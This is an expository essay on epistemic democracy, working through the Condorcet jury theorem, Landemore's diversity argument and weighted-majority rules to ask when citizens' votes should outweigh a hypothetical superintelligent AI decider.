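# Do the Hong–Page and Condorcet Arguments for Democracy Survive a Superintelligent Decision-Maker?

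## What do epistemic democrats claim, and which rivals did they have in mind?

Epistemic democracy is the view that democracy is justified, at least in part, because it tends to reach good or correct decisions. Most familiar defences of democracy appeal instead to equality, fairness or consent, and those would hold even if voters often chose badly. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, gave one of the boldest versions of the epistemic defence in *Democratic Reason* (2012/2013), arguing that groups open to everyone will tend to decide better than smaller groups of abler people.

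Much of this literature relies on two formal results. In his jury theorem of 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that, given some assumptions about how voters err, the majority of a large group of voters who are each slightly better than a coin flip is almost sure to be right. In their "diversity trumps ability" theorem of 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page showed that, under certain conditions, a random team of problem solvers can outperform a team of the individually best ones. Epistemic democrats have used both results to compare people with other people. Whether the results still favour the many over a machine that judges far better than any human depends on what exactly these democrats claimed.

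### Decisions that can be wrong

The approach requires that decisions can be right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry describes an epistemic justification as one on which democracy, under the right conditions, reaches decisions that are "correct according to procedure-independent standards" more reliably than the alternatives do. A standard is independent of the procedure when the vote itself does not make the answer correct. For example, a unanimous vote to build a dam in the wrong valley will not protect a town from flooding. Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, gives peace, economic development and low infant mortality as standards of this kind. She asks the reader to grant that some such standard exists and leaves aside the harder question of what makes a choice right.

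Someone who thinks that politics only adds up preferences won't grant this standard, because on that view a majority has no mistakes to avoid. But granting it also creates a problem for the democrat. If a majority can be wrong, somebody else might be wrong less often, and it is then natural to ask why they shouldn't decide instead.

### Epistocracy

That arrangement is called epistocracy: rule by those who know more, or a system that gives them more political power. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), built the word from the Greek for knowledge. Plato's philosopher-kings are the pure case. John Stuart Mill wanted a milder version, in which every adult has a vote and the better educated have several. Estlund finds Mill's scheme formidable, and part of his answer concerns the quality of decisions. Even if education makes people better rulers, he says, the educated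 may also have more than their share of some bias, of race or class for instance, that cancels the gain.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) presents the argument for epistocracy as follows. Political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know the answers should rule, so the elite should rule. Many democrats have replied that political questions have no true answers, and others that everybody knows the answers about equally well. Estlund relies on neither reply and instead attacks the step from knowing to ruling. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he asks the expert, "what makes you boss?"

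That question has the same force however clever the expert is. Landemore's own answer to epistocracy does not. She accepts that there are better and worse answers, and says that on most political questions the group will probably be smarter than "any a priori defined subset of its members". Nobody then has to ask whether the wise are entitled to rule, because the wisest candidate is already the whole people. This is an elegant way out, but it works only if the comparison comes out in the people's favour. (Landemore does not rest democracy on it alone. She presents it as a supplement to arguments from fairness and equality, and one that might reach people whom those arguments leave cold.)

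Epistocrats can accept a comparison on these terms. A contributor to the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016) argues that we ought to adopt some form of epistocracy if it performs better than democracy, realistic flaws included. The writer sees good reason to expect that some workable form would, but admits that this involves speculation, since nobody has tried the most promising forms.

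### Landemore's argument, step by step

Landemore divides a democratic decision into two phases. People first deliberate, which brings out problems and possible solutions, and then vote to choose among the solutions. She argues that a group's success in both phases depends on how able its members are and how differently they think. She uses Hong and Page's term, cognitive diversity, for differences in how people represent problems and search for solutions. She expects it to correlate with differences of sex, class or ethnicity but does not equate it with them. She also excludes differences of values, which she thinks would get in the way.

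Landemore (2012), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, illustrates what diversity does for deliberation with an invented example of three French deputies who must pick a city for a pilot programme. The deputies share a scale that scores each city out of ten, which Hong and Page call a value function, and all three recognise the better city once somebody names it. The deputy from Calvados could think of Marseille (7) or Caen (10), but gets stuck on Marseille. The deputy from Corrèze starts with Paris (8) and the one from Pas de Calais with Grenoble (9), though both have Caen somewhere in mind. Each is at a local optimum, a solution that deputy cannot improve although a better one exists. When they talk, they drop Marseille for Paris, and then Paris, which is expensive, for Grenoble. The deputy from Calvados, by now thinking about middling cities, comes up with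 Caen. Three copies of that deputy would probably have stayed at Marseille however long they talked.

The example illustrates the mechanism clearly. It also shows people who each had the best answer available but failed to reach it alone. A deputy who reliably thought of Caen first would not have needed the other two.

Voting works differently because counting votes does not separate good reasons from bad ones. On Page's account, ability and diversity matter equally in voting, and the group gains because errors cancel. Suppose a repair will cost $100,000 and two people guess $80,000 and $130,000. They are off by $20,000 and $30,000, but their average guess is off by only $5,000. By what Page calls the Diversity Prediction Theorem, the squared error of the average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus the variance of the guesses. Here, in thousands of dollars,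 that is 650 − 625 = 25. By this measure, a group never does worse than its average member, and for a given level of individual error, it does better the more its members' guesses differ. It can still do worse than its best member. If a third person guesses $101,000, she is closer than the average of the other two, and averaging her guess with theirs would make it less accurate.

Landemore prefers this account of majority rule to Condorcet's because the gains begin with as few as three voters, whereas the jury theorem's main benefit comes with very large numbers. She concedes that, on either account, majority rule amplifies the mistake when voters share the same false belief.

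To turn this into an argument for democracy, Landemore has to show why diversity is a reason to include everyone, since a varied team of problem solvers is not an electorate. She says the "cheapest, simplest way" to secure cognitive diversity is to let more people in, even if that lowers average ability somewhat. If twelve people think more diversely than one, then 43 think more diversely than twelve, and 500 more diversely still. She thinks nobody can tell in advance which problems a government will face, and so which differences will matter, which is why she would not hand-pick a small team for maximum variety. Where a whole population cannot deliberate together, she would choose representatives by lottery, since a random sample keeps the population's variety.

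Landemore calls this step the "Numbers Trumps Ability Theorem", but calling it a theorem overstates it, because it rests on the empirical assumption that diversity rises with numbers. She grants that this assumption will not always hold but finds it more plausible than the reverse. She also requires that the members clear some threshold of ability, that the group be of a workable size, and that the comparison hold constant such things as conflicts of value, communication costs and the time available. Ancell (2016), in *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)*, rejects the inference altogether and takes Hong and Page's results to suggest that at least some non-democratic arrangements would do better than democracy.

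Landemore's real-life case is Wooster Square, a neighbourhood in New Haven, Connecticut, where muggers targeted residents crossing a bridge on their way home. The police first parked a car nearby in the evenings, but the muggings resumed whenever it left. Using an undercover officer in January did not work either. At a later meeting, somebody proposed lighting the bridge. A city technician explained that a high-voltage system underneath made electric lights difficult, and someone else suggested solar lamps. The city's accountant said the city could not afford them, and another participant suggested federal stimulus money. The city put up three lamps for $40,000.

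Landemore presents this story as a group of non-experts outdoing the experts, here the police. That seems a little strong, since the winning group included a technician and an accountant who each supplied a fact that no resident had. The story does show that a mixed group can outdo one kind of specialist, at least when everybody wants the same thing. Landemore herself says that only a lasting fall in crime would show that the lamps were the right choice.

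### The rivals are human

In a passage of *Democratic Reason* that Ancell quotes, Landemore claims that democracy is likely to be a better procedure than any non-democratic one, "such as a council of experts or a benevolent dictator". Her reasons for this general claim are facts about people. Choosing the ablest people reduces diversity, she says, because those who trained in the same school and trade tend to think alike. Larger groups are more diverse because people are born with different talents and live different lives. *Epistemic Democracy and Sortition* (2014), a review on Equality by Lot, notes that she also draws on Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, in which political and business elites predicted the outcomes of decisions about as accurately as laypeople did. That finding counts against a council of experts, but it is not evidence about a nonhuman forecaster.

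The benevolent dictator comes closest to a single superhuman judge. But a human dictator has only one person's time and experience, so it is easy to see what the public could add. Landemore's claim that the group beats any subset of its members doesn't cover an AI, because an AI isn't one of the members. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) contains a similar objection, that her argument assumes the benefits of diversity arise within a shared cognitive architecture. This leaves open what happens when one agent's abilities differ in kind from those of human groups.

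### A superintelligent decider

A superintelligent decider is a hypothetical AI that judges far better than any person or human group in most fields and whose judgment settles the decision. No AI system in 2026 fits this description. The strongest models outperform most specialists on some well-specified tasks in mathematics and programming, but they still need human direction on longer, less well-defined work. Good scores on questions with checkable answers also fall far short of showing that a model judges better than whole publics and governments.

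This definition doesn't quite settle the matter in advance. Under it, the machine judges better than everyone in "most fields", but a particular political decision may depend on something the machine has never learned, such as which streets people avoid after dark. The definition also leaves open whether the machine would do better still with the public's help.

The definition combines an ability with a position of authority, and one can exist without the other. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) warns against sliding from "seeing more" to "judging better", because the ability to detect errors does not by itself confer the authority to choose which ones to correct. The same AI could hold three different positions at the Wooster Square meetings. As a tool, it would map the muggings when a resident asked. As an adviser, it would study the case and recommend solar lamps, which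 the neighbours would be free to refuse. As a decider, it would order the lamps.

Citizens can also have different roles: casting the deciding vote, supplying evidence, or setting aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the American philosopher John Dewey with the point that experts who can solve a problem still need the public to tell them where the problems are. Thomas Christiano proposes that citizens choose the ends of policy and leave the means to experts. In Wooster Square, citizens would decide how much the city should spend on safety, and experts would choose the lamps.

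An argument for one of these roles is easily mistaken for an argument for another. Estlund points out that the wise could listen to a full public discussion and then vote among themselves. So even if citizens' contributions improve a decision, it doesn't follow that citizens should make it. Under a superintelligent decider, citizens by definition no longer have the deciding vote, but they might still supply evidence and set aims.

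The oldest version of the problem is in Aristotle's argument against Plato, which Estlund retells. Aristotle thought that even the wisest person in a city would usually do better by deliberating with the next wisest, much as several high scorers working together on an exam would beat the top scorer. But he allowed that someone might be so much wiser than everybody else that she had nothing to gain and much to lose by consulting them. In that case she ought to rule, and it would be ridiculous for the others to claim authority over her. Among human beings this exception can be treated as a curiosity, but a superintelligent decider, if anyone built one, might fit it exactly. Do the two theorems favour the many over any single knower, or only over human ones?

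## What does the Condorcet jury theorem prove, and what does it assume about voters?

Condorcet's theorem relates the chance of a correct majority to the number of people voting. It assumes a choice between two options, one of which is correct whatever anybody thinks. Every voter has the same competence, meaning a probability above one half of picking the correct option in that kind of decision. The voters are also independent, so learning whether one is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be correct as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and this probability approaches certainty. Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the first formal proof in 1812. The theorem was then forgotten until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered it in the twentieth century.

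The table gives the chance, in per cent, that the majority is correct at three levels of competence.

| Number of voters | Competence 0.45 | Competence 0.51 | Competence 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 51 | 55 |
| 3 | 42.5 | 51.5 | 57.5 |
| 101 | 16 | 58 | 84 |
| 1,001 | 0.1 | 74 | 99.9 |

If each of a thousand voters has a 55% chance of choosing the correct one of two options, the majority will almost always choose it. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that with competence of only 0.51, the majority decision of 100,000 voters would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. Modern democracies usually have larger electorates, yet none is this reliable, so Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that something in the assumptions must be wrong.

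### Why larger groups do better

The limit follows from the law of large numbers. If 1,001 voters each have a 0.55 chance of being right, about 551 of them will be right on average, and the actual number will typically be within about 16 of that. A majority needs 501, so the correct side loses only if it falls about 50 votes short of its average, which is about three times the usual scatter. With 101 voters, the average is between 55 and 56, the usual scatter is 5, and a majority needs 51, so the correct side loses about one time in six. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, but the scatter grows only with its square root.

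A separate argument shows that the chance of a correct majority also rises each time two voters join a group of odd size. The new voters can change the result only if the existing majority leads by a single vote and both of them vote against it. If competence is p, they overturn wrong majorities and correct ones in the ratio p to 1−p. At p = 0.55, they reverse 55 wrong decisions for every 45 correct ones.

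For a group of 2m+1 voters, the net gain from the extra pair is C × (p(1−p))^(m+1) × (2p−1), where C is the number of ways of choosing m people out of 2m+1. For a lone voter with competence 0.55, m is zero and the gain is 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.10, or about 0.025, which is the rise from 55% to 57.5% in the table.

The last factor, 2p−1, is negative when competence is below one half, so each additional pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right. At a competence of 0.45, the majority of a thousand voters is wrong almost every time. At exactly one half, group size makes no difference. The theorem therefore gives no independent reason to think crowds are wise, because adding voters only amplifies their existing tendency to be right or wrong.

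Evidence about voters' competence has to come from outside the theorem. In *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Romaniega Sancho (2021) estimates how likely majority rule is to become reliable in a large enough electorate, before we know anything about the voters. He concludes that it almost surely will not. This result depends on how one spreads the initial probabilities over possible electorates, and evidence that voters are competent could overturn it, but it puts the burden of proof on defenders of democracy.

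### The less troublesome assumptions

*Bridging Dependence* (2026), a paper on correlated votes, lists five assumptions in the original theorem: voters are independent, they are equally competent, they are more likely to be right than wrong, each chooses exactly one option, and there are only two options.

The restriction to two options matters little. "Jury Theorems" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) describes a result by Christian List and Robert Goodin that covers any finite number of options, where the option with the most votes wins. Voters can then be right less than half the time, provided that each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. The assumption that voters are equally competent is a more serious restriction, since a few very good judges may do better without the rest of the group.

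The theorem also requires people to vote for what they believe, and someone who cares only about a correct result might not. Suppose nine jurors decide by majority and one of them thinks the defendant is guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight split evenly. In that case four competent colleagues believe the defendant is innocent, which ought to make her less sure of guilt, so she votes to acquit. If all nine reasoned this way, they would acquit a defendant they all thought guilty. But each juror's reasoning assumes that the others vote sincerely, which would be false if they all did the same. In a large electorate, the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that even a slight wish to vote honestly will outweigh any strategic reason not to.

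### Why a secret ballot does not make voters independent

Independence is the most criticized assumption. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another's votes, but it doesn't guarantee independence, because people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes for the same reasons.

Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this with a government that asks its economic advisers, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. The government stops the advisers from communicating and goes with the majority. All of them read the same published figures, and if these make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will make the same mistake. The same thing happens if they all rely on one mistaken theory about how the prices of certain financial contracts move. The weather could also have this effect by giving everybody a headache. The Stanford Encyclopedia's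 entry adds shared language, concepts and methods to the list of common causes, and these are much harder to remove than a temporary influence like the weather.

Common causes matter because they make one person's error informative about another's. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich 2008) gives an example with 100 voters. Suppose we know which option is correct and learn that 99 of them chose the other one. We would suspect that something had misled them, and we would expect the hundredth voter to be wrong too. If the votes were independent in Condorcet's sense, we would learn nothing about the last vote from the 99 errors.

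Even a small correlation between votes can greatly reduce the benefit of adding voters. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent voters whose average vote would be as variable as that of a correlated group. For n voters with a correlation of γ between any two of them, the number is n/(1+(n−1)γ). If the correlation is 0.01, then 1,001 voters are equivalent to about 91 independent ones by this measure, and no electorate, however large, is equivalent to more than 100.

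But this formula measures how much the vote share varies, and two electorates with the same correlation can differ greatly in how often the majority is right. Suppose a steady electorate has a competence of 0.59 in good conditions and 0.51 in bad ones, with both equally common, while an erratic electorate has a competence of 0.57 four times in five and 0.47 the rest of the time. Average competence is 0.55 in both, and the correlation between voters is about 0.006 in both. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 in the steady electorate, because competence is above one half even in bad conditions. In the erratic electorate it approaches 80%, because competence is below one half a fifth of the time, and adding voters then makes a wrong majority more likely.

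*Odds Law* proves in general that shared conditions keep the majority's error rate above some fixed level, however many people vote, exactly when they can push voters' chance of being right below one half. Otherwise they only slow the majority's approach to certainty. This is compatible with earlier work by Krishna Ladha, summarised in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026). He found conditions under which a majority of correlated voters is still more accurate than its average member, though strong positive correlation can keep it from approaching certainty.

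### Independence or competence, but rarely both

The natural repair is to hold the common causes fixed. Once we know which figures the economists saw, which theories they used and what the weather was like, learning that one economist was wrong doesn't help us predict whether another was. A conditional version of the jury theorem therefore requires voters to be independent only given the relevant facts. It still concludes that majorities of larger groups are more likely to be right, with a probability that approaches certainty, but each voter must be more likely right than wrong whatever those facts turn out to be.

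The theorem needs votes to be independent and voters to be competent given the same facts, and these conditions are hard to meet together. Economists may be right about most recessions, but they were not more likely to be right than wrong given the evidence in 2007. If we hold enough facts fixed to make the votes independent, some combinations of those facts will be misleading, and voters will not be competent in those cases. If we hold only a few facts fixed, voters can be competent on average across easy and difficult cases, but common causes will make their votes correlate again.

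Dietrich makes the same point by distinguishing a single decision from a class of decisions. Across all criminal trials, judges are probably right more often than wrong, because trials with misleading evidence are the exception. (He adds that a judge who noticed being wrong more often than right could simply reverse each judgment, although this assumes that judges later find out who was guilty.) Across that class, however, the judges' votes are not independent. Within one particular trial their votes may well be independent, but we can't tell whether the judges are competent on it without knowing whether the evidence is misleading. To know that, we would need to know whether the defendant is guilty, and then we wouldn't need the vote.

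When voters are competent only on average and common causes affect their judgments, a crowd can be less accurate than one person. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine that half of all problems are easy, and each voter gets those right 99% of the time. The other half are difficult, and each voter gets those right 49% of the time. A single voter is therefore right 74% of the time. A very large group is right on nearly every easy problem and wrong on nearly every difficult one, so its accuracy falls toward 50%. With 1,001 voters, it is already down to about 63%.

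### The competence-sensitive theorem

Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem still assumes that votes are independent given the facts, but it makes a weaker assumption about competence. Voters may do worse than a coin on some problems, as long as a competence of 0.51 is at least as common as one of 0.49, a competence of 0.60 is at least as common as one of 0.40, and so on. The example with 0.99 and 0.49 violates this condition, because voters there have a competence of 0.49 half the time and never one of 0.51.

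If voters pass the test, majority votes are more reliable in larger groups, but their reliability no longer approaches certainty. It approaches the proportion of problems on which voters do better than chance, plus half the proportion on which they do exactly as well as chance. Suppose voters have a competence of 0.6 on 80% of problems and 0.4 on the rest. One voter is right 56% of the time and a group of 101 about 79% of the time, but no group exceeds 80%.

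These premises are much more believable than Condorcet's, but whether political decisions satisfy them is an open question. Officials may settle many of the easy questions without a vote. The questions that reach the public could then include a larger share of difficult ones, and the easy ones might no longer outnumber them.

The competence-sensitive theorem removes an awkward feature of Condorcet's, which seems to count against discussion. Talking gives voters more causes in common, so some readers of Condorcet concluded that citizens should make up their minds separately. On that view, Landemore's two phases, in which people first deliberate and then vote, would look like a mistake. In the competence-sensitive version, the discussion is among the facts we hold fixed, so it doesn't threaten independence as long as nobody simply copies another person's vote. Discussion helps the majority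 if it turns difficult problems into easy ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann think both discussion and education can do this, whereas in Condorcet's version neither seems to matter much, since a large enough group of barely competent voters is almost infallible anyway. But discussion can also spread misleading evidence, which makes the majority less likely to be right.

### The ceiling that shared evidence sets

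Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, work out the limit on a majority's accuracy when every voter sees the same evidence. In a trial, the facts of the crime influence the votes only through the evidence, and most legal systems forbid jurors to use any other source of information. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, every juror sees the same misleading evidence.

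They then imagine an ideal observer who does not know whether the defendant is guilty but reads the evidence as well as anyone could. Jurors are competent, meaning each is more likely than not to agree with this ideal reading. By the same reasoning as before, as the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal reading. But that reading is wrong whenever the evidence is misleading, so the chance of a correct verdict approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

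Suppose the evidence is misleading one time in ten, and let q be the chance that the majority reads it as the ideal observer would. The majority is correct if it reads sound evidence properly or misreads misleading evidence, which has probability 0.9q + 0.1(1−q) = 0.1 + 0.8q. A single juror who agrees with the ideal reading 60% of the time is therefore correct 58% of the time. With 101 such jurors, q is about 0.98 and the majority is correct about 88% of the time. Since q can't exceed 1, adding more jurors can't raise the chance of a correct verdict above 90%.

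Unanimity does not help either. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset, and the evidence is misleading one time in ten whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Even if ten million jurors all vote to convict, the probability that the defendant is guilty is still only 90%. A court that requires a 95% probability of guilt could never convict on such evidence, however many jurors it called.

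The ceiling would rise if each new voter brought new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient. If the tests were fully independent, enough of them would settle the diagnosis. But full independence is implausible even here, because some feature of the patient's body might spoil every test in the same way. According to the entry, political decisions usually rest on a limited body of evidence, which more voters can interpret but not add to. That may be a little too pessimistic, since citizens experience the same policy differently, and the ceiling applies only to the evidence they share.

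### Which conclusion survives, and against whom

Dietrich and Spiekermann's entry reaches a different verdict on each of the theorem's two conclusions. It calls the claim that huge groups are infallible "untenable", even as an approximation of how large democracies perform. It treats the claim that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones as defensible, given premises like those of the competence-sensitive theorem. The entry is not an independent endorsement of their approach, and neither is their handbook chapter *Jury theorems*, which gives the same verdict and rejects infallibility in almost all real applications. But the example of misleading evidence is enough to refute infallibility without relying on their authority. Dietrich suggests that the infallibility claim is usually plausible if "correct" means only "justified by all the information that the voters hold between them",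 because a very large majority may well meet that standard.

All of these results compare a group with a smaller group or with a single voter from the same population. They place no limit on the competence of a judge outside the group. If 1,001 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time reach the right majority decision 99.9% of the time, an outsider who is right 99.99% of the time still does better, and the theorem doesn't rule out such an outsider.

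In the example above, a machine that read the shared evidence ideally would be right 90% of the time under Dietrich and List's model. The jury only approaches that figure as it grows. The machine could do better than 90% only if it had evidence that the jurors never saw.

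## When does one very good judge beat a majority?

Even if an AI would beat the majority of a large electorate, it should not necessarily ignore the voters, because less accurate judges can improve on a more accurate one. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives an example with five independent judges, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. One of the two best judges deciding alone is right 90% of the time, and a simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time. The group does best, at 92.7%, if the two best judges decide when they agree and the other three decide by majority when they don't.

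### How much each vote should count

This arrangement is a weighted vote. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved which weights are best, and Shapley and Grofman give the same result. Suppose that independent judges choose between two options that are equally likely to be right beforehand, and that we know every judge's competence. The most accurate rule gives a judge of competence p the weight ln(p/(1−p)), adds up the weights on each side, and picks the heavier side.

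A judge's log-odds weight is ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the odds that the judge is right. A judge who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20. A judge who is right half the time has a weight of zero. A judge who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so a vote for one option counts as support for the other. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) mentions a case where this makes sense, a spacecraft sensor that has drifted so far out of calibration that it is reliably wrong.

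To see where the formula comes from, suppose a judge with a competence of 0.9 picks option A and two judges with a competence of 0.6 pick option B. If A is right, the chance of that split is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is right, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If the two options were equally likely beforehand, A is now four times as likely to be right as B. We get the same 4 by dividing the first judge's odds of being right, 9, by the product of the other two judges' odds, 1.5 × 1.5. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, which is why we can add weights like votes. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) describes the result as in effect a restatement of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. If one option was more likely to be right before the vote, it starts with a higher total.

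One judge should decide alone when that judge's weight exceeds everyone else's combined. Shapley and Grofman give the example of three judges with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. Their weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85, so the best judge outweighs the other two together. (The paper prints smaller numbers because it uses base-10 logarithms, mislabelled as natural ones, but the base doesn't affect which side wins.) If the weakest judge improves from 0.55 to 0.65, the other two judges' combined weight rises to 1.02, and the best rule becomes a simple majority, which is right 71.9% of the time. In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision*, Nitzan and Paroush treat "democratic" majority rule and "elitist" rule by an expert as special cases of one theorem.

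In slightly larger groups, the best rule usually lies between following the best judge and giving every judge an equal vote. Berend and Sapir (2006), in *Range of Asymptotic Behaviour of the Optimality Probability*, report simulations in which judges' competences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. With three judges, following the best one is optimal 67.5% of the time. With five, it is optimal 19.9% of the time, an equal vote only 2.2%, and some other weighting the rest of the time. These percentages measure how often each rule is optimal, not how often it gives the right answer. A rule that differs from the optimal one only in rare splits, such as when the best judge disagrees with everyone else, can still be right almost always.

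The formula requires everyone's competence, but rough estimates may be enough. Abramowitz and colleagues consider five experts with competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The best expert should decide alone, with 90% accuracy, against 82% for a simple majority. They then add a chair with a competence of only 0.6, who rates the experts by how often they would agree with the chair. The chair gives the best expert too little weight, but the group is still right 89.8% of the time.

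### An AI among independent citizens

An AI with a competence of 0.999 has a weight of ln(999) = 6.91, and a citizen with a competence of 0.55 has a weight of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. If there are 34 citizens or fewer, the AI should decide alone, because their combined weight is less than its own. If 35 citizens all vote against it, their combined weight is 7.02 and they should prevail.

Thirty-five people who are each right 55% of the time can outweigh an AI that errs once in a thousand decisions, provided they vote independently and all vote against it. Each vote multiplies the odds against the AI's choice by 11/9. Thirty-four votes multiply them by 918, which is not quite enough to offset the AI's 999-to-1 odds of being right, but thirty-five multiply them by 1,122.

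In a larger electorate, opposing votes cancel, so only the lead matters. If 1,001 citizens divide 518 to 483, the majority leads by 35 votes and should still prevail over the AI. The table gives the lead citizens need to overrule an AI that errs once in a thousand decisions, and one that errs once in a million.

| Competence of each citizen | Weight of each citizen | Lead needed if the AI errs once in 1,000 | Lead needed if the AI errs once in 1,000,000 |
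|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 173 | 346 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 35 | 69 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 18 | 35 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 9 | 17 |

Citizens voting without the AI would need a much larger electorate to match its accuracy. A simple majority of about 950 citizens with a competence of 0.55 is right 99.9% of the time. Matching an AI that errs once in a million decisions takes about 2,250 such citizens. Cutting the AI's error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles its weight, from 6.91 to 13.82. Each tenfold cut adds 2.3, which is less than the combined weight of 12 of these citizens.

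If 1,001 such citizens vote alongside the AI that errs once in a thousand decisions, the best rule is to follow the citizens' majority when it leads by at least 35 votes and the AI otherwise. This rule is wrong about 3 times in 100,000, compared with 100 times for the AI alone and about 70 for the citizens alone. The correct side leads by at least 35 votes about 98% of the time, so the AI would only decide close votes.

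No machine could plausibly be as accurate as the best voting rule applied to a million independent citizens, each with a competence of 0.51. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, prove that the best rule errs with a probability of at most e^(−Φ/2). To get Φ, we multiply each judge's weight by the amount by which that judge's competence exceeds one half, and add up the results. For these citizens Φ is about 400, so the chance of error is at most e^(−200), or about 10^(−87).

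*The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress* (2021) gives a related condition under which a society's best single voter outperforms the whole society. Enough voters must have a competence close to 1, and the average competence must exceed one half by no more than a constant times √(ln n / n), where n is the number of voters. For a million voters, the square root is about 0.004. So if voters were independent, a large society would nearly always do better than its best member, unless its average member was almost exactly as accurate as a coin flip.

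All of these calculations assume independence. Berend and Kontorovich call this the only truly restrictive assumption, because we can estimate from data how often each option tends to be right.

### Citizens who make the same mistakes

Shared evidence, as in Dietrich and List's jury, can keep a crowd of any size from being right more than 90% of the time. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating a bloc of voters with correlated judgments as a single judge, whose weight is the log-odds of the bloc's accuracy when it uses its best internal rule. A crowd with a 90% ceiling then has a weight of at most 2.20, even if it contains ten million people. Eleven independent citizens who are each right 55% of the time would have a slightly larger combined weight if they all agreed.

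The AI's weight of 6.91 is much larger than this crowd's, but with only two judges, any difference in weight is enough to decide the outcome. If the AI and the crowd agree, there is nothing to settle, and if they disagree, the better judge is more likely to be right. Abramowitz and colleagues likewise conclude that, for any two competent judges, the best rule is to let the better one decide. The crowd's vote therefore never changes the decision, but it can change how confident we should be in it. Before the crowd votes, the odds that the AI is right are 999 to 1. If the crowd's errors are independent of the AI's, those odds fall to 111 to 1 when the crowd disagrees and rise to about 9,000 to 1 when it agrees.

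This conclusion does not require the AI's errors to be independent of the crowd's. Suppose that in 10,000 decisions the AI makes 10 mistakes and the crowd 1,000. Suppose also, in the crowd's favour, that it is right every time the AI is wrong. The two then disagree 1,010 times, and the AI is right in 1,000 of those cases. Siding with the crowd in every disagreement would correct 10 mistakes and introduce 1,000.

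Citizens may also make the same mistakes because they follow the same person. Grofman and colleagues describe a large group in which each voter has a 20% chance of copying an opinion leader and otherwise votes independently with a 60% chance of being right. When the leader is right, about 68% of the group votes correctly. When the leader is wrong, only about 48% does. The majority is therefore right exactly when the leader is, which is 60% of the time, and adding voters does not help.

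They also calculate how much weight such a bloc should lose. Suppose 35 citizens with a competence of 0.55 all vote the same way, and each has a 20% chance of copying a leader among them. Their combined votes weigh about 4.7 instead of 7.0, which is no longer enough to overrule the AI.

The AI could become the opinion leader if it advised the public before a vote. If citizens had a competence of 0.55 and only slightly more than one in eleven followed the AI, a large electorate would be wrong whenever the AI was. The majority would then be as accurate as the AI. People might take the vote for an independent check, but it could not catch any of the AI's mistakes.

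### Votes that show where the AI errs

The argument for always following the better of two judges assumes that each judge is equally competent in every case. But an AI's competence of 0.999 is an average over many decisions, and its mistakes may cluster in a few of them. Suppose 8 of its 10 mistakes in 10,000 decisions fall among 100 decisions about street safety. On those decisions the AI is right only 92% of the time. If a majority of residents is right 95% of the time on the same 100 decisions, the residents should make them, even if the majority is right only 90% of the time overall. This would reduce the number of mistakes on street safety from 8 to 5.

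The size of a majority can also be a guide to when to trust it. Suppose a crowd is right 90% of the time. On four questions out of five its vote is lopsided, and it is right on 99.99% of these. On the rest its vote is close, and it is right half the time. A lopsided vote from this crowd has a weight of 9.21, more than the AI's 6.91. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time on both sorts of question, the best rule is to follow the crowd on lopsided votes and the AI on close ones. This makes about 3 mistakes in 10,000, compared with 10 for the AI alone. Dietrich and List's jurors can't help in this way, because even their unanimous verdicts are no more reliable than the evidence.

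An AI might instead report its confidence in each case. Suppose it is right 99.9% of the time on average but only 90% confident about one decision, and that its stated confidence is reliable. Its weight in that case is 2.20, so 11 independent citizens, each with a competence of 0.55, should prevail if they all vote against it. If it is 52% confident, its weight is 0.08, and a single such citizen who disagrees should prevail.

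Even the crowd whose accuracy never exceeds 90% would then be useful whenever the AI's confidence fell below 90%, as long as the crowd was still right 90% of the time on those questions. That is a demanding condition, because questions that are hard for a very capable AI may well be hard for people too, and the crowd's accuracy could fall along with the AI's.

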